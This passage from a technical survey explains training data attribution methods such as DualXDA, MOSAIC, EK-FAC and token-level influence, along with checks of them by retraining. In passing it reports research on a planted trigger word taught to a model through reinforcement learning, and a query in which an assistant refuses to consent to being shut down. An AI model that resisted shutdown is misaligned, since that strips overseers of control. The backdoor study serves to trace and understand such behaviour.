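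The rise may show that the network relied more on the square, but the harmful training images were also more likely to contain a square, which could explain the rise too. Measuring only the images that contain one would separate these effects. The size of the square also limits how many of the top 10% of pixels can fall inside it. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the top 10% is about 102. If the square were five pixels wide, then even with a perfect heatmap, only 25 of them could be inside it.

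The two patch experiments test different abilities:

| | Sheep and cows | Dogs, ships and automobiles |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with the patch | Sheep | 0% to 100% of dogs |
| Is the patch in the test image? | No | Yes, on ships |
| Typical error | Sheep classified as a cow | Ship classified as a dog |
| Where to look for training images with the patch | Helpful end, by the last-layer calculation | Harmful end |
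| Could ordinary saliency show the patch? | No | Yes |

Only the sheep experiment has an artifact that a saliency map of the test image cannot reveal, and the evidence from that experiment is a single published example. The CIFAR-10 experiment has many more heatmaps, but an ordinary saliency map of a ship could also reveal that the network relies on the square. The training heatmap additionally shows that the network learned this from images of dogs.

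### Paired heatmaps from one score

The methods so far highlight parts of the training image only. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, split a single influence score into a heatmap for the training image and another for the test image. Their later version of the method, DualXDA, adds these heatmaps to the DualDA ranking described earlier, which uses a support vector machine as the last layer. The DualDA score divides exactly into one share for each last-layer feature $k$:

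$$\tau_c = \lambda_{ic}\, f_i\cdot f_{\text{test}} = \sum_k R_k, \qquad R_k = \lambda_{ic}\, f_{i,k}\, f_{\text{test},k}.$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation carries these shares back to the pixels. Suppose unit $k$ receives the inputs $a_j$ through the weights $w_{jk}$. The basic rule gives input $j$ the relevance

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k.$$

An input that supplied 30% of a unit's total therefore receives 30% of that unit's relevance. Total relevance stays about the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to roughly $\tau_c$. The method goes backward twice from the same starting shares, once through the test image's activations and once through the training image's.

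The test heatmaps for all the training images add up to approximately the ordinary saliency heatmap for the test image, so they show how much of each highlighted region is due to each training image. This is because the support vector machine's weights for class $c$ are $w_c = \sum_i \lambda_{ic} f_i$. Adding up the shares from all the training images therefore gives feature $k$ a total of $w_{c,k} f_{\text{test},k}$, which is its contribution to the class score. Relevance propagation for the test image would normally start from these contributions.

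However, a feature's share is zero if either image lacks that feature. In the sheep experiment, a feature that responds only to the red square would be zero in the test image, so it would give the square no relevance in either heatmap. Paired heatmaps show what two images have in common, so they are poorly suited to finding an artifact that is missing from the test image.

Yolcu and colleagues use the "flat" propagation rule in the first ten layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network, to make the heatmaps easier to read. This rule divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their weights. So the heatmap can show that a snout mattered, but it isn't reliable evidence about individual pixels within the snout.

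### A handwritten 9 classified as a 3

In one *DualView* example, the network classified a handwritten 9 as a 3. The paired heatmaps connect strokes in the 9 to strokes in particular training digits.

For example, suppose the last layer has three features, the training image of a 3 has a coefficient of 0.1 for the class "3", and the training image of a 9 has a coefficient of $-0.1$.

| Feature | Test 9 | Training 3 | Training 9 | Share from the 3 | Share from the 9 | Sum |
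|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower curve | 2 | 2 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Upper arc | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Closed loop | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | | +0.55 | −0.45 | +0.10 |

The lower curve is the strongest evidence that the digit is a 3. The loop is barely closed, so it is only weak evidence against a 3. The upper arc counts equally for and against a 3, so it would not appear in an ordinary heatmap of the test digit. The paired heatmaps would show it twice, as support from the training 3 and as opposition from the training 9.

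Yolcu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a photograph that VGG-16 correctly classified as a wolf. In the ordinary heatmap, the ears and fur supported the prediction, but the eyes and snout counted against it. The paired heatmaps suggest the network learned from its training set that this kind of face is more typical of a fox. The strongest opposing images were all foxes, and their eyes and snouts matched the wolf's. Some of the supporting images were wolves with clearly visible faces, and for these the same features counted in favour.

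All the strongest supporting images also showed wolves among grass or leaves, and parts of the background supported the prediction in the ordinary heatmap. The network may therefore also use habitat to recognise wolves. Replacing the background of the test photograph would be a simple way to check.

The researchers also edited a handwritten 2 and recomputed its scores. Of the five training digits that most supported the prediction, only the top three shared its upper arc. Removing the arc reduced the top three scores by about 67% and the other two by about 51%. Removing the base reduced the top three by about 60% and the other two by about 70%. Both results fit the heatmaps, although the differences are modest and come from one digit. The edits test only the heatmaps of the test image, since neither the training images nor the network changed.

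### Gorillas and nearly identical heatmaps

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild et al., 2026) applies DualXDA to a vision transformer that recognises individual gorillas in photographs from the wild. The network was not trained to recognise sex, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict it from the network's internal representations. On photographs of gorillas not used in training, the best such classifier could tell a randomly chosen male from a randomly chosen female about 91% of the time. The DualXDA heatmaps explain this added classifier's predictions, not the network's identification of individual gorillas.

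Most heatmaps highlighted the face and parts of the body that differ between the sexes. When a female was nursing an infant, the heatmap often highlighted the infant too. Nolting and colleagues call this a potential shortcut. A nursing infant is good evidence that an adult is female, but a classifier that relied on it could do worse on females without infants. The heatmap alone doesn't show whether the prediction would change if the infant were covered.

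For this application, the researchers used propagation rules designed for attention layers, since transformers need different rules from convolutional networks. They also replaced the usual black reference point with each photograph's average colour, because a black reference would have erased much of a dark gorilla from the heatmap.

A third problem remained. The test heatmaps for a given test photograph were often almost identical across training images, and only the sign differed between males and females. This follows from the formula for the shares. Suppose two training images have the features $(10, 1)$ and $(10, 2)$ and the test image has $(10, 1)$. Before multiplication by the coefficients, the shares are $(100, 1)$ and $(100, 2)$. The large feature that all three images have in common largely determines both heatmaps, so the difference between the training images is barely visible.

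The gorilla network's representations are similar in this way, so ten matching heatmaps are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A user should check how similar the training representations are before counting such heatmaps as agreement. Subtracting the average representation from each training image's features before computing the shares might help. In a two-class support vector machine whose coefficients add up to zero, this changes the individual shares but not the final prediction.

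Nolting and colleagues also removed each gorilla's photographs from the training set in turn and refitted the classifier. Removing any one gorilla changed the classifier's test score by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing some of the gorillas that contributed most improved the score. A training image can therefore contribute heavily to the classifier's decision without being necessary or even helpful.

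### Patches and phrases in vision-language models

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu et al., 2026) extends the approach to models that take images and text as input and produce text. Its method, MOSAIC, inserts a sparse autoencoder into one of the model's later layers. At each word or image patch, only a few of the autoencoder's features, called latents, are active. Words and patches share the same set of latents, so one latent can be active for both the word "bottle" and a picture of a bottle.

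If $r_{tj}$ is the activation of latent $j$ at position $t$ in a training example, its contribution to the influence score is

$$A_{tj} = r_{tj}\,\frac{\partial I(z, z_{\text{test}})}{\partial r_{tj}}.$$

This is gradient times input, applied to latents instead of pixels. Adding the contributions at all positions gives the latent's total contribution, and adding only those within a phrase or an image region shows where its influence comes from. In one example, influential training photographs showed cough medicine and similar containers. Their influence came through latents for medicine, a bottle and the wooden surface under it.

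The method uses an approximation to the inverse Hessian and computes influence only for the parameters above the autoencoder, about 600 million. The explanation therefore leaves out whatever the layers below learned from the training example.

In ordinary autoencoders, latents were often active across much of the image. Yao and colleagues added training penalties that favour compact regions and match them to phrases. With a Qwen model on a visual question-answering dataset, the average share of patches on which a latent was active fell from 68.8% to 12.0%. The heatmaps became easier to read, but the penalties were designed to produce compact regions, so this isn't evidence that the original model divides images in the same way.

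A better test is to remove latents and see whether the answers change. On the same dataset with a Gemma model, removing the 256 most influential latents changed 38.3% of predictions, while removing the 256 most active changed 8.3%. Keeping only the top 64 by influence preserved 75.0% of the original answers, compared with 48.3% for the top 64 by activation. The influential latents clearly matter to the model's answers, but this test doesn't show that the model learned to use them from the training examples in the explanation. Showing that would require retraining.

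Yao and colleagues also removed the image from the test input and recomputed all the scores. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between old and new scores was between 0.54 and 0.80 for latents and between −0.80 and −0.56 for training examples. They conclude that the image strongly affects which training examples matter but has less effect on the concepts involved.

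The negative correlations are puzzling, because unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero, and these rankings are closer to reversed. The latent comparison uses absolute values, so it would not detect a change of sign. If the training-example scores kept their signs, a test gradient that reversed direction without the image could explain much of the contrast. Running both comparisons with signs, and then both without, would show whether the concepts are really more stable.

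### Subject, style and background in image generators

A user of an image generator may care more about where a style came from than about particular pixels. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, address this by giving each group of model parameters its own weight in the influence score. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 600 images, with 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. They then generated images from prompts that combined a subject, a style and a background.

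For each aspect, gradients from a different part of the model were best at finding the training images. The best gradients for style tended to come from earlier layers, while those for background came from particular attention components. Weighting the gradients to suit each aspect can give separate rankings of training images for the subject, style and background of the same generated image.

These rankings score whole training images and don't include heatmaps. Differentiating each score with respect to the training image could in principle show which parts of a painting influenced the generated style. However, Li and colleagues counted a training image as correct if it belonged to the matching category, without retraining the model to check whether the image had affected the result. A heatmap based on such a ranking would still need that check.

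## Token-level influence in language models

A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, reading one token and predicting the next. The gradient for a training text is therefore a sum with one term per position, so the text's influence score splits exactly into one share per position. Unlike the training heatmaps described so far, this split needs no derivative with respect to the training input.

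### One share per position

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for training data attribution, start from a single linear layer with weight matrix $W$. At position $t$ of a training text, the layer receives a vector $a_t$ and outputs $W a_t$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the text's total loss with respect to that output. Raising the weight in row $j$ and column $k$ by a tiny amount changes output $j$ at position $t$ by that amount times $a_{t,k}$, so the loss changes by $g_{t,j}\,a_{t,k}$ times that amount. Adding up the positions gives

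$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t g_t a_t^\top.$$

Now let $V$ be this layer's part of the test gradient after multiplication by the inverse Hessian, arranged in the same shape as $W$. The layer's contribution to the influence score is the sum of the products of matching entries in $V$ and $\nabla_W L$, which equals

$$\sum_t g_t^\top V a_t.$$

Each term is one position's share, and adding the shares from all layers gives a training heatmap.

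If we leave out the Hessian, $V$ is itself a sum over the positions $u$ of the test text, with vectors $a'_u$ and $g'_u$. Each share then splits again, into one term for every pair of positions:

$$\sum_t \sum_u \,(a_t \cdot a'_u)\,(g_t \cdot g'_u).$$

A pair scores high if the layer receives similar inputs at the two positions and the losses pull its outputs in similar directions.

For example, take the training text "water contains hydrogen" and the test text "water has hydrogen". The model makes a prediction at two positions in each. Suppose the layer's vectors are as follows.

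| Position | Token read | Token predicted | Input vector | Gradient vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | water | contains | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Training 2 | contains | hydrogen | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Test 1 | water | has | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Test 2 | has | hydrogen | (1, 1) | (0, −1) |

For the two positions that predict "hydrogen", the input vectors have a dot product of 3 and the gradient vectors a dot product of 2, so the pair scores 6. The other pairs work the same way:

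| | Test 1 (has) | Test 2 (hydrogen) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 (contains) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Training 2 (hydrogen) | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | −4 | 7 | 3 |

Multiplying out the two weight gradients and taking their dot product also gives 3. The table's rows provide a training heatmap, and its columns provide a test heatmap.

Storing the vectors can also save memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full gradient has about 16.8 million entries, while the vectors for a 512-token text have 4.2 million. But comparing every pair of positions becomes slow for long texts, so the library estimates how much computation each method needs for each layer and uses the one that needs less. Liu and colleagues report 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library on average, and ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics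 cards.

### A position's share is not the token's effect

The share of 4 belongs to the position whose input token is "contains", so a heatmap would highlight "contains" although the model was learning to predict "hydrogen". *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the 2023 paper in which Roger Grosse and colleagues brought token-level influence to large language models, warns that real heatmaps also place the highlight one token early. When the phrase "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the colour appears on "President".

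Moving every highlight one token to the right doesn't fully solve the problem. The vector $a_t$ carries information from all earlier tokens, and $g_t$ includes the effect of position $t$ on all later predictions. If a model gathers the content of a sentence at the full stop, the full stop can receive a large share even though replacing it would change little. In the example above, replacing "water" in the training text could change both rows of the table.

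Grosse and colleagues also learned little from the sign of an individual token's share. They use the shares to find the sentence or paragraph that mattered. They tried two other scores that correspond more closely to erasing a token.

**Erasing an output token.** A text of $T$ tokens gives the model up to $T$ prediction problems. We can drop one of them from the training loss and leave the token in place as context for the rest. The effect on the influence score is

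$$o_t = -\,s^\top \nabla_\theta \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $s$ is the test gradient after multiplication by the inverse Hessian, as before. These scores also add up exactly to the influence score, because the training loss is the sum of the prediction losses. They are quick to compute. Move the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the test output more likely, and record how much the log-probability of each training token rises. One extra pass through the text scores all its tokens.

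**Erasing an input token.** This method shrinks the token's embedding towards zero while keeping the prediction targets the same. The rate at which the influence score changes is given by gradient times input, so this is training-feature attribution again. Scoring all tokens together takes two backward passes, one before and one after the small parameter move. The token scores don't generally add up to the influence score.

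The most influential training text for the query "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" contains nearly the same sentence, and the three scores highlight different words in it.

| Score | What it measures | Do the scores add up to the influence score? | Highlighted word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position's share | The part of the weight gradient computed at this position | Yes | of |
| Output token | The effect of learning to predict this token | Yes | hydrogen |
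| Input token | The effect of having this token as context | No | water |

Only the last two are very informative about the sentence. In another example, a story about a man dying of thirst, the shares highlighted "he" and "well", while the output-token scores highlighted "monster" and "anything to drink". These are two chosen examples, but the output-token score also has the clearest meaning of the three and would be a sensible default.

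### EK-FAC

Computing any of the three scores requires multiplying the test gradient by the inverse Hessian. Koh and Liang's iterative solver has to run again for every test output. Grosse and colleagues instead approximate the matrix once, using Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (EK-FAC), and reuse the approximation for every test output. They start from the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ and simplify it in three steps.

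1. Ignore the interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block of $G$.
2. Within a layer, assume that the inputs $a$ and the output gradients $g$ vary independently. The block then depends only on two small matrices, $A = \mathbb E[aa^\top]$ and $S = \mathbb E[gg^\top]$.
3. Keep the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which are the directions in which inputs and gradients vary, but measure the curvature along each combined direction from the data.

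The gradients in these averages come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, because the averages then approximate $G$.

Let $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors and $\Lambda_{ij}$ the measured curvatures. To multiply a gradient matrix $M$ by the damped inverse, rotate it into the new directions, divide each entry by its curvature plus the damping, and rotate it back:

$$R = Q_S^\top M Q_A, \qquad R'_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\Lambda_{ij} + \lambda}, \qquad V = Q_S R' Q_A^\top.$$

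For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the full block of $G$ would have about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 50 million.

Step 3 matters for text because gradients at different positions are related. The sum of 100 unrelated gradients has an average squared size about 100 times that of one gradient, but if the gradients are identical, it is 10,000 times as large. Grosse and colleagues treat positions as independent when they estimate $A$ and $S$, but measure the curvatures from the gradients of whole texts, which reflect these relationships.

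To test the approximation, they compared influence scores for 500 training examples with the proximal Bregman response function, the quantity that influence scores track in neural networks. On several small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative solver, and both were more accurate than plain gradient dot products. They didn't test whether the scores predict the results of retraining, because that would have taken too much compute. The scores cover only the parameters of the feed-forward layers, leaving out attention and embeddings.

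### Choosing which output to explain

A user usually wants to explain a model's answer, not the question it received. Grosse and colleagues therefore split each query into a prompt and a completion, and measure only

$$f(\theta) = \log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt};\, \theta).$$

In one query, the prompt asks an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down, and the completion is its refusal. The prompt affects the influence scores because the model conditions on it, but the scores don't count how much a training text raises the probability of the user's question. The same formula works for a single word or phrase in the completion, with everything before it as the prompt.

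The researchers studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and in most experiments searched at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens. They compressed the query gradients so that many fit in memory at once, which let them avoid recomputing the training gradients for every query.

In the smallest model, the most influential sequences for the shutdown query shared little with it beyond phrases such as "continue existing", while in the largest they shared themes such as survival. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of the research, reports that the English sequences that influenced the original query also influenced its Korean and Turkish translations, and that this effect grew much stronger with model size. A training heatmap for a large model may therefore highlight text that shares no words with the output it helps to explain.

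Any single sequence had little influence. A score of 1 would mean that adding one copy of the sequence to the training data makes the completion about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1, an increase of about 10%, were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries whose scores the paper plots. A heatmap of the top sequence therefore shows where only a small part of the answer came from.

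Influence also depended on word order. A training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. This is another reason to look at the context of a highlighted token, not just the token.

### Steps towards and away from an output

The output-token score compares the model before and after a tiny move towards the test output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* makes two larger moves from the trained model, taking ten gradient steps that make a generated text more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. A diagonal approximation of the curvature matrix keeps these steps from disturbing the model's other knowledge. The method needs no training gradients for each new query, because on the training texts it only has to run the two altered models.

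Call the altered parameters $\theta_{\text{toward}}$ and $\theta_{\text{away}}$. Each token of a training text gets the score

$$d_t = \log p_{\theta_{\text{toward}}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_{\text{away}}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

and the score for the whole text is the absolute value of the average $d_t$. Taking the absolute value hides whether the training text made the output more or less likely. Opposite token scores can also cancel in the average, so it makes sense to look at the signed token scores too.

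The researchers trained two small models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg. To test a ranking, they took one gradient step on the top training segments and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed, in either direction. With the top ten segments, the results were:

| Ranking method | Change, Wikipedia | Change, Gutenberg |
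|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| TrackStar (compressed gradients) | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| Steps in both directions | 77.7% | 355.1% |

Keyword search was better when only the top Wikipedia segment counted, at 159.1% compared with 133.8%. With the top three Wikipedia segments, the steps away from the output achieved 83.4% on their own, compared with 22.5% for the steps towards it and 101.2% for both.

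This test resembles the paper's method, since both measure how gradient steps on one text change the probability of another. Retraining provides more independent evidence. For four generated texts, the researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 Gutenberg segments that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. The loss on the generated texts was higher when the removed segments were chosen by the paper's method than by the others. All these tests score whole segments, so they don't show whether the highlighted tokens were the right ones.

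### When a few tokens carry the evidence

Token scores can also explain why a ranking misses the right document. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught invented facts to a 4-billion-parameter language model, so that they knew which training documents contained each fact. One task used a made-up function that always returned the same made-up value, and the other used an arbitrary rule that sent objects to one of two queues. For a fact stated in $N$ documents, they counted how many of those documents an attribution method placed in its top $N$.

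Most gradient methods did badly. EK-FAC found 70% of the correct documents on the function task when each fact had one document, but only 45% when each had 50. The researchers attribute the drop to redundancy, meaning the same fact repeated in differently worded documents. However, they kept the number of training steps about the same, so the model saw each document 200 times in the first case and 4 times in the second, which may explain some of the drop.

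They also added distractors, short texts in the same format as the test questions but about other functions. EK-FAC's average over different values of $N$ then fell from 59% to 6%.

The token scores suggested a cause. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their scores. The usual cross-entropy loss makes this worse. If the model gives a training token probability $p$, then

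$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The factor $1-p$ comes from the same error term that makes plain influence rankings favour badly fitted examples. It is close to zero for tokens that the model predicts confidently, which after successful training often include the tokens that state the fact.

Yu and colleagues remove the factor by using the gradient of the negative log-odds, the expression in brackets on the right. They then score each document by the average of its ten highest token scores. The table shows the average share of correct documents found with and without these two changes.

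| Task | Gradient dot product | Gradient dot product, both changes | EK-FAC | EK-FAC, both changes | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 7% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Functions with distractors | 0% | 99% | 6% | 100% | 96% |
| Queue rules | 4% | 31% | 19% | 55% | 100% |

The changes also affected which words scored highest. In a document about a queue rule, the highest cross-entropy scores went to the names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th of 1,500. With log-odds scores, the words that matched the answer scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

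Dilution explains only part of this failure. The standard score also divides by document length, which gave the distractors, at about 12 tokens, roughly a twentyfold advantage over the fact documents, at about 250. When the log-odds scores were summed over all tokens instead of averaged, the gradient dot product found 85% of the correct documents among distractors, and EK-FAC found 99%. Most of the failure could therefore be fixed without selecting any tokens. The influence functions of Grosse and colleagues already use the sum over tokens.

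Keyword search matched or beat the improved methods in most cases, because each function had a unique name and each rule had its own vocabulary. The benchmark shows how to fix gradient methods, but not that they are worth using for facts that a text search can find.

Retraining experiments support the change of loss. On FTRACE-TREX, an existing set of factual questions, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked training documents and retrained the model. When they used log-odds as the loss and averaged only the top ten tokens, the drop in accuracy at the largest number of removals rose from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. Most of the gain came from the log-odds, since averaging only the top ten tokens rather than all of them made a difference of at most six points.

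The log-odds scores do not add up to the original influence score. They also no longer estimate the effect of giving a training text slightly more weight, because a token has little effect on the parameters once the model has confidently learned it. They are better understood as showing which tokens have gradients that point in the same direction as the test output's, whether or not the model still has something to learn from them. Relative influence involves a similar trade-off for whole examples.

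These findings also raise a question about a filter that Grosse and colleagues use. They found that sequences with nearly all their influence on a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so they marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t c_t^2}}{\sum_t |c_t|}$$

was above two thirds, where $c_t$ is the share of position $t$. Two tokens with equal shares and nothing elsewhere give 0.71, which is above the limit, and three give 0.58. A long document that states a fact in two tokens could fail this test too. It is safer to read such documents before discarding them.

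### A planted trigger in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training texts are the model's own responses, and rewards determine which of them become more likely. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradients can identify the responses that caused a model to learn a new behaviour. Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up on ten examples, training ran for 1,000 steps. In the first 200 steps, about half of the responses were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT".

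In an earlier, similar setup, retraining without the bonus responses reduced the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random responses made no difference.

Gradients of whole responses didn't reliably locate the behaviour. One test checked whether a gradient score ranked responses with "QZXBT" above responses to the same prompt without it, where 0.5 is chance. After correction for fluency (how likely each response was under the model), the three runs scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the second model, its score fell from 0.624 to 0.526. Without the correction, the gradients predicted "QZXBT" no better than fluency alone.

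The gradients of the trigger tokens gave more consistent results. Nautiyal compared them with two targets, one built from "QZXBT" where it appeared in the model's own responses and one built from "QZXBT" placed at the start of a reply.

| Run | Cosine with target from real responses | Cosine with target at start of reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | −0.027 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.295 | −0.111 |

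In all three runs, the trigger tokens aligned with the target from real responses, and the lower end of each confidence interval was above 0.1. The other target was useless or misleading. Anyone explaining a behaviour should therefore compute the test gradient in a context where the model shows it.

The alignment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both gradients are for learning to produce the same token in similar contexts. The model also uses the same parameters to read and to predict a token, which could increase the similarity. Nautiyal calls the result a lead and token-level attribution the more promising direction. A stronger test would score the original training responses only on their trigger tokens, and check whether those that earned the bonus rank above others that also contain "QZXBT".

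## How the combined explanation fails and how to check it

A training heatmap can look just as convincing when the influence estimate or the ranking behind it is wrong, so each step needs its own check.

### Influence estimates that retraining contradicts

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the results of retraining. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough to invert the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation also fell in deeper networks.

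For larger networks, each of the 40 training images with the most influence on a test image was removed in turn, and training continued from the existing parameters. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, test image with highest loss | MNIST, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
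| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Accuracy also varied between test images. In a separate experiment with the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, so one successful check doesn't validate the explanations for other inputs.

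On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images. But the actual changes were unreliable too, since two more epochs of training with nothing removed changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the validation procedure may cause some of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times per setting and found no significant effect of network depth or width. On handwritten digits, the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, a sign that the parameters had left the minimum where the influence function applied. They also give two examples with a rank correlation of 0.85, but the estimated changes matched the actual ones in only one. However, estimates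 for their larger networks still agreed poorly with retraining, so their argument doesn't show that influence estimates are reliable for such networks.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the results of three ways of removing a training example, using 20 random MNIST training images per network. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response function |
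|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 images, unrelated rankings can have a correlation of 0.4 or -0.4 by chance. Random images are also a harder test than the most influential ones, because removing them usually has less effect. Still, the last column is much better than the other two, which fits the earlier point that the scores describe a small adjustment to the current model.

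A heatmap doesn't show whether the influence estimate behind it is wrong. Researchers can check the estimates by removing groups of training examples, retraining, and comparing the resulting changes with the estimated ones. Retraining with nothing removed measures the ordinary variation between runs. The comparison should cover the order of the effects as well as their size, because adding up influence scores tends to underestimate the effect of removing a group, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey.

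### Scores that hold for one training run

Even an accurate estimate may apply to only one training run. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (another gradient-based method) vary considerably when the training data is shuffled differently.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how training data affects the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. It finds that some examples drastically change this distribution without necessarily changing its average. The paper also derives influence functions without assuming a convex loss, as a limit of differentiating through the steps of training. This better justifies using influence functions in deep networks, but the justification applies to a distribution of models, and a user usually has only one model.

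Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested how far attribution can follow a single training run. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and scored blocks of 512 tokens with MAGIC, which differentiates the test loss through the actual training steps. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores overflowed. After the researchers limited the size of the gradients to prevent this, the linear datamodeling scores for two seeds were 0.22 and 0.17, too low to distinguish from chance with 12 retrained models per seed.

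Attribution was much more accurate over short stretches, scoring 0.86 to 0.99 in four 100-step windows in the larger model. A plain gradient dot product from one checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retraining runs. Training heatmaps based on the gradient cosine may also be inaccurate, because the cosine is closely related to that dot product.

When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlation of individual blocks between runs was at most 0.09. Patterns across types of text did carry over, with worked arithmetic examples and isolated arithmetic facts 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data. A claim that the model learned something from a particular text may therefore hold only for a single run, while a claim about a type of text can be more general.

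Researchers can check for this problem by training a second model with another seed and repeating the attribution. If the top examples differ but the same words or objects stand out in them, it is better to report the pattern and present the individual examples only as illustrations.

The attribution method also has to match the way the model was trained. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) introduces a version of influence for AdamW, a common optimizer, to correct the largest error from a method's configuration. The paper identifies the learning rate and the length of training as the main factors behind the remaining approximation error.

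### Rankings and the removal check

Some ranking errors are easy to see. If the same few training examples come first for unrelated test inputs, the method is probably returning outliers. Finding other errors requires a removal check, such as the one Han and colleagues ran on BERT.

They removed 10% of the 10,000 training examples at a time, using 50 test inputs for sentiment analysis, 30 for inference, and five seeds. Besides the most supportive examples, they tried removing three other groups.

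| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive | −6.00% ± 1.12% | −11.62% ± 2.09% |
| Most opposed | +0.17% ± 0.50% | +2.01% ± 1.44% |
| Scores closest to zero | −1.30% ± 0.54% | +1.01% ± 0.97% |
| Random | −1.67% ± 0.54% | +0.13% ± 1.07% |

The supportive end of the ranking clearly contains examples that matter. The evidence that the opposing end does too is weaker, especially in inference, where the ranges for opposing and random examples overlap.

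The comparison with random removal may make the ranking look better than it is. Many of the most supportive examples probably have the predicted label, so removing them changes the balance of the classes. Suppose a third of the inference examples have the label "entailment", and all 1,000 removed examples have it too. The label's share then falls from 33% to 26%, which alone could lower the model's confidence in it. Removing random examples with the same labels would be a better control.

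The removal check also deletes 1,000 whole texts at once, so it validates the ranking of training examples but not the words highlighted within them. The result would be the same even if every heatmap highlighted the wrong words.

A ranking can also change when the test input changes very slightly. If $\delta$ is a small change to the test input, the test gradient changes by about

$$\big[\nabla_{x_{\text{test}}}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta.$$

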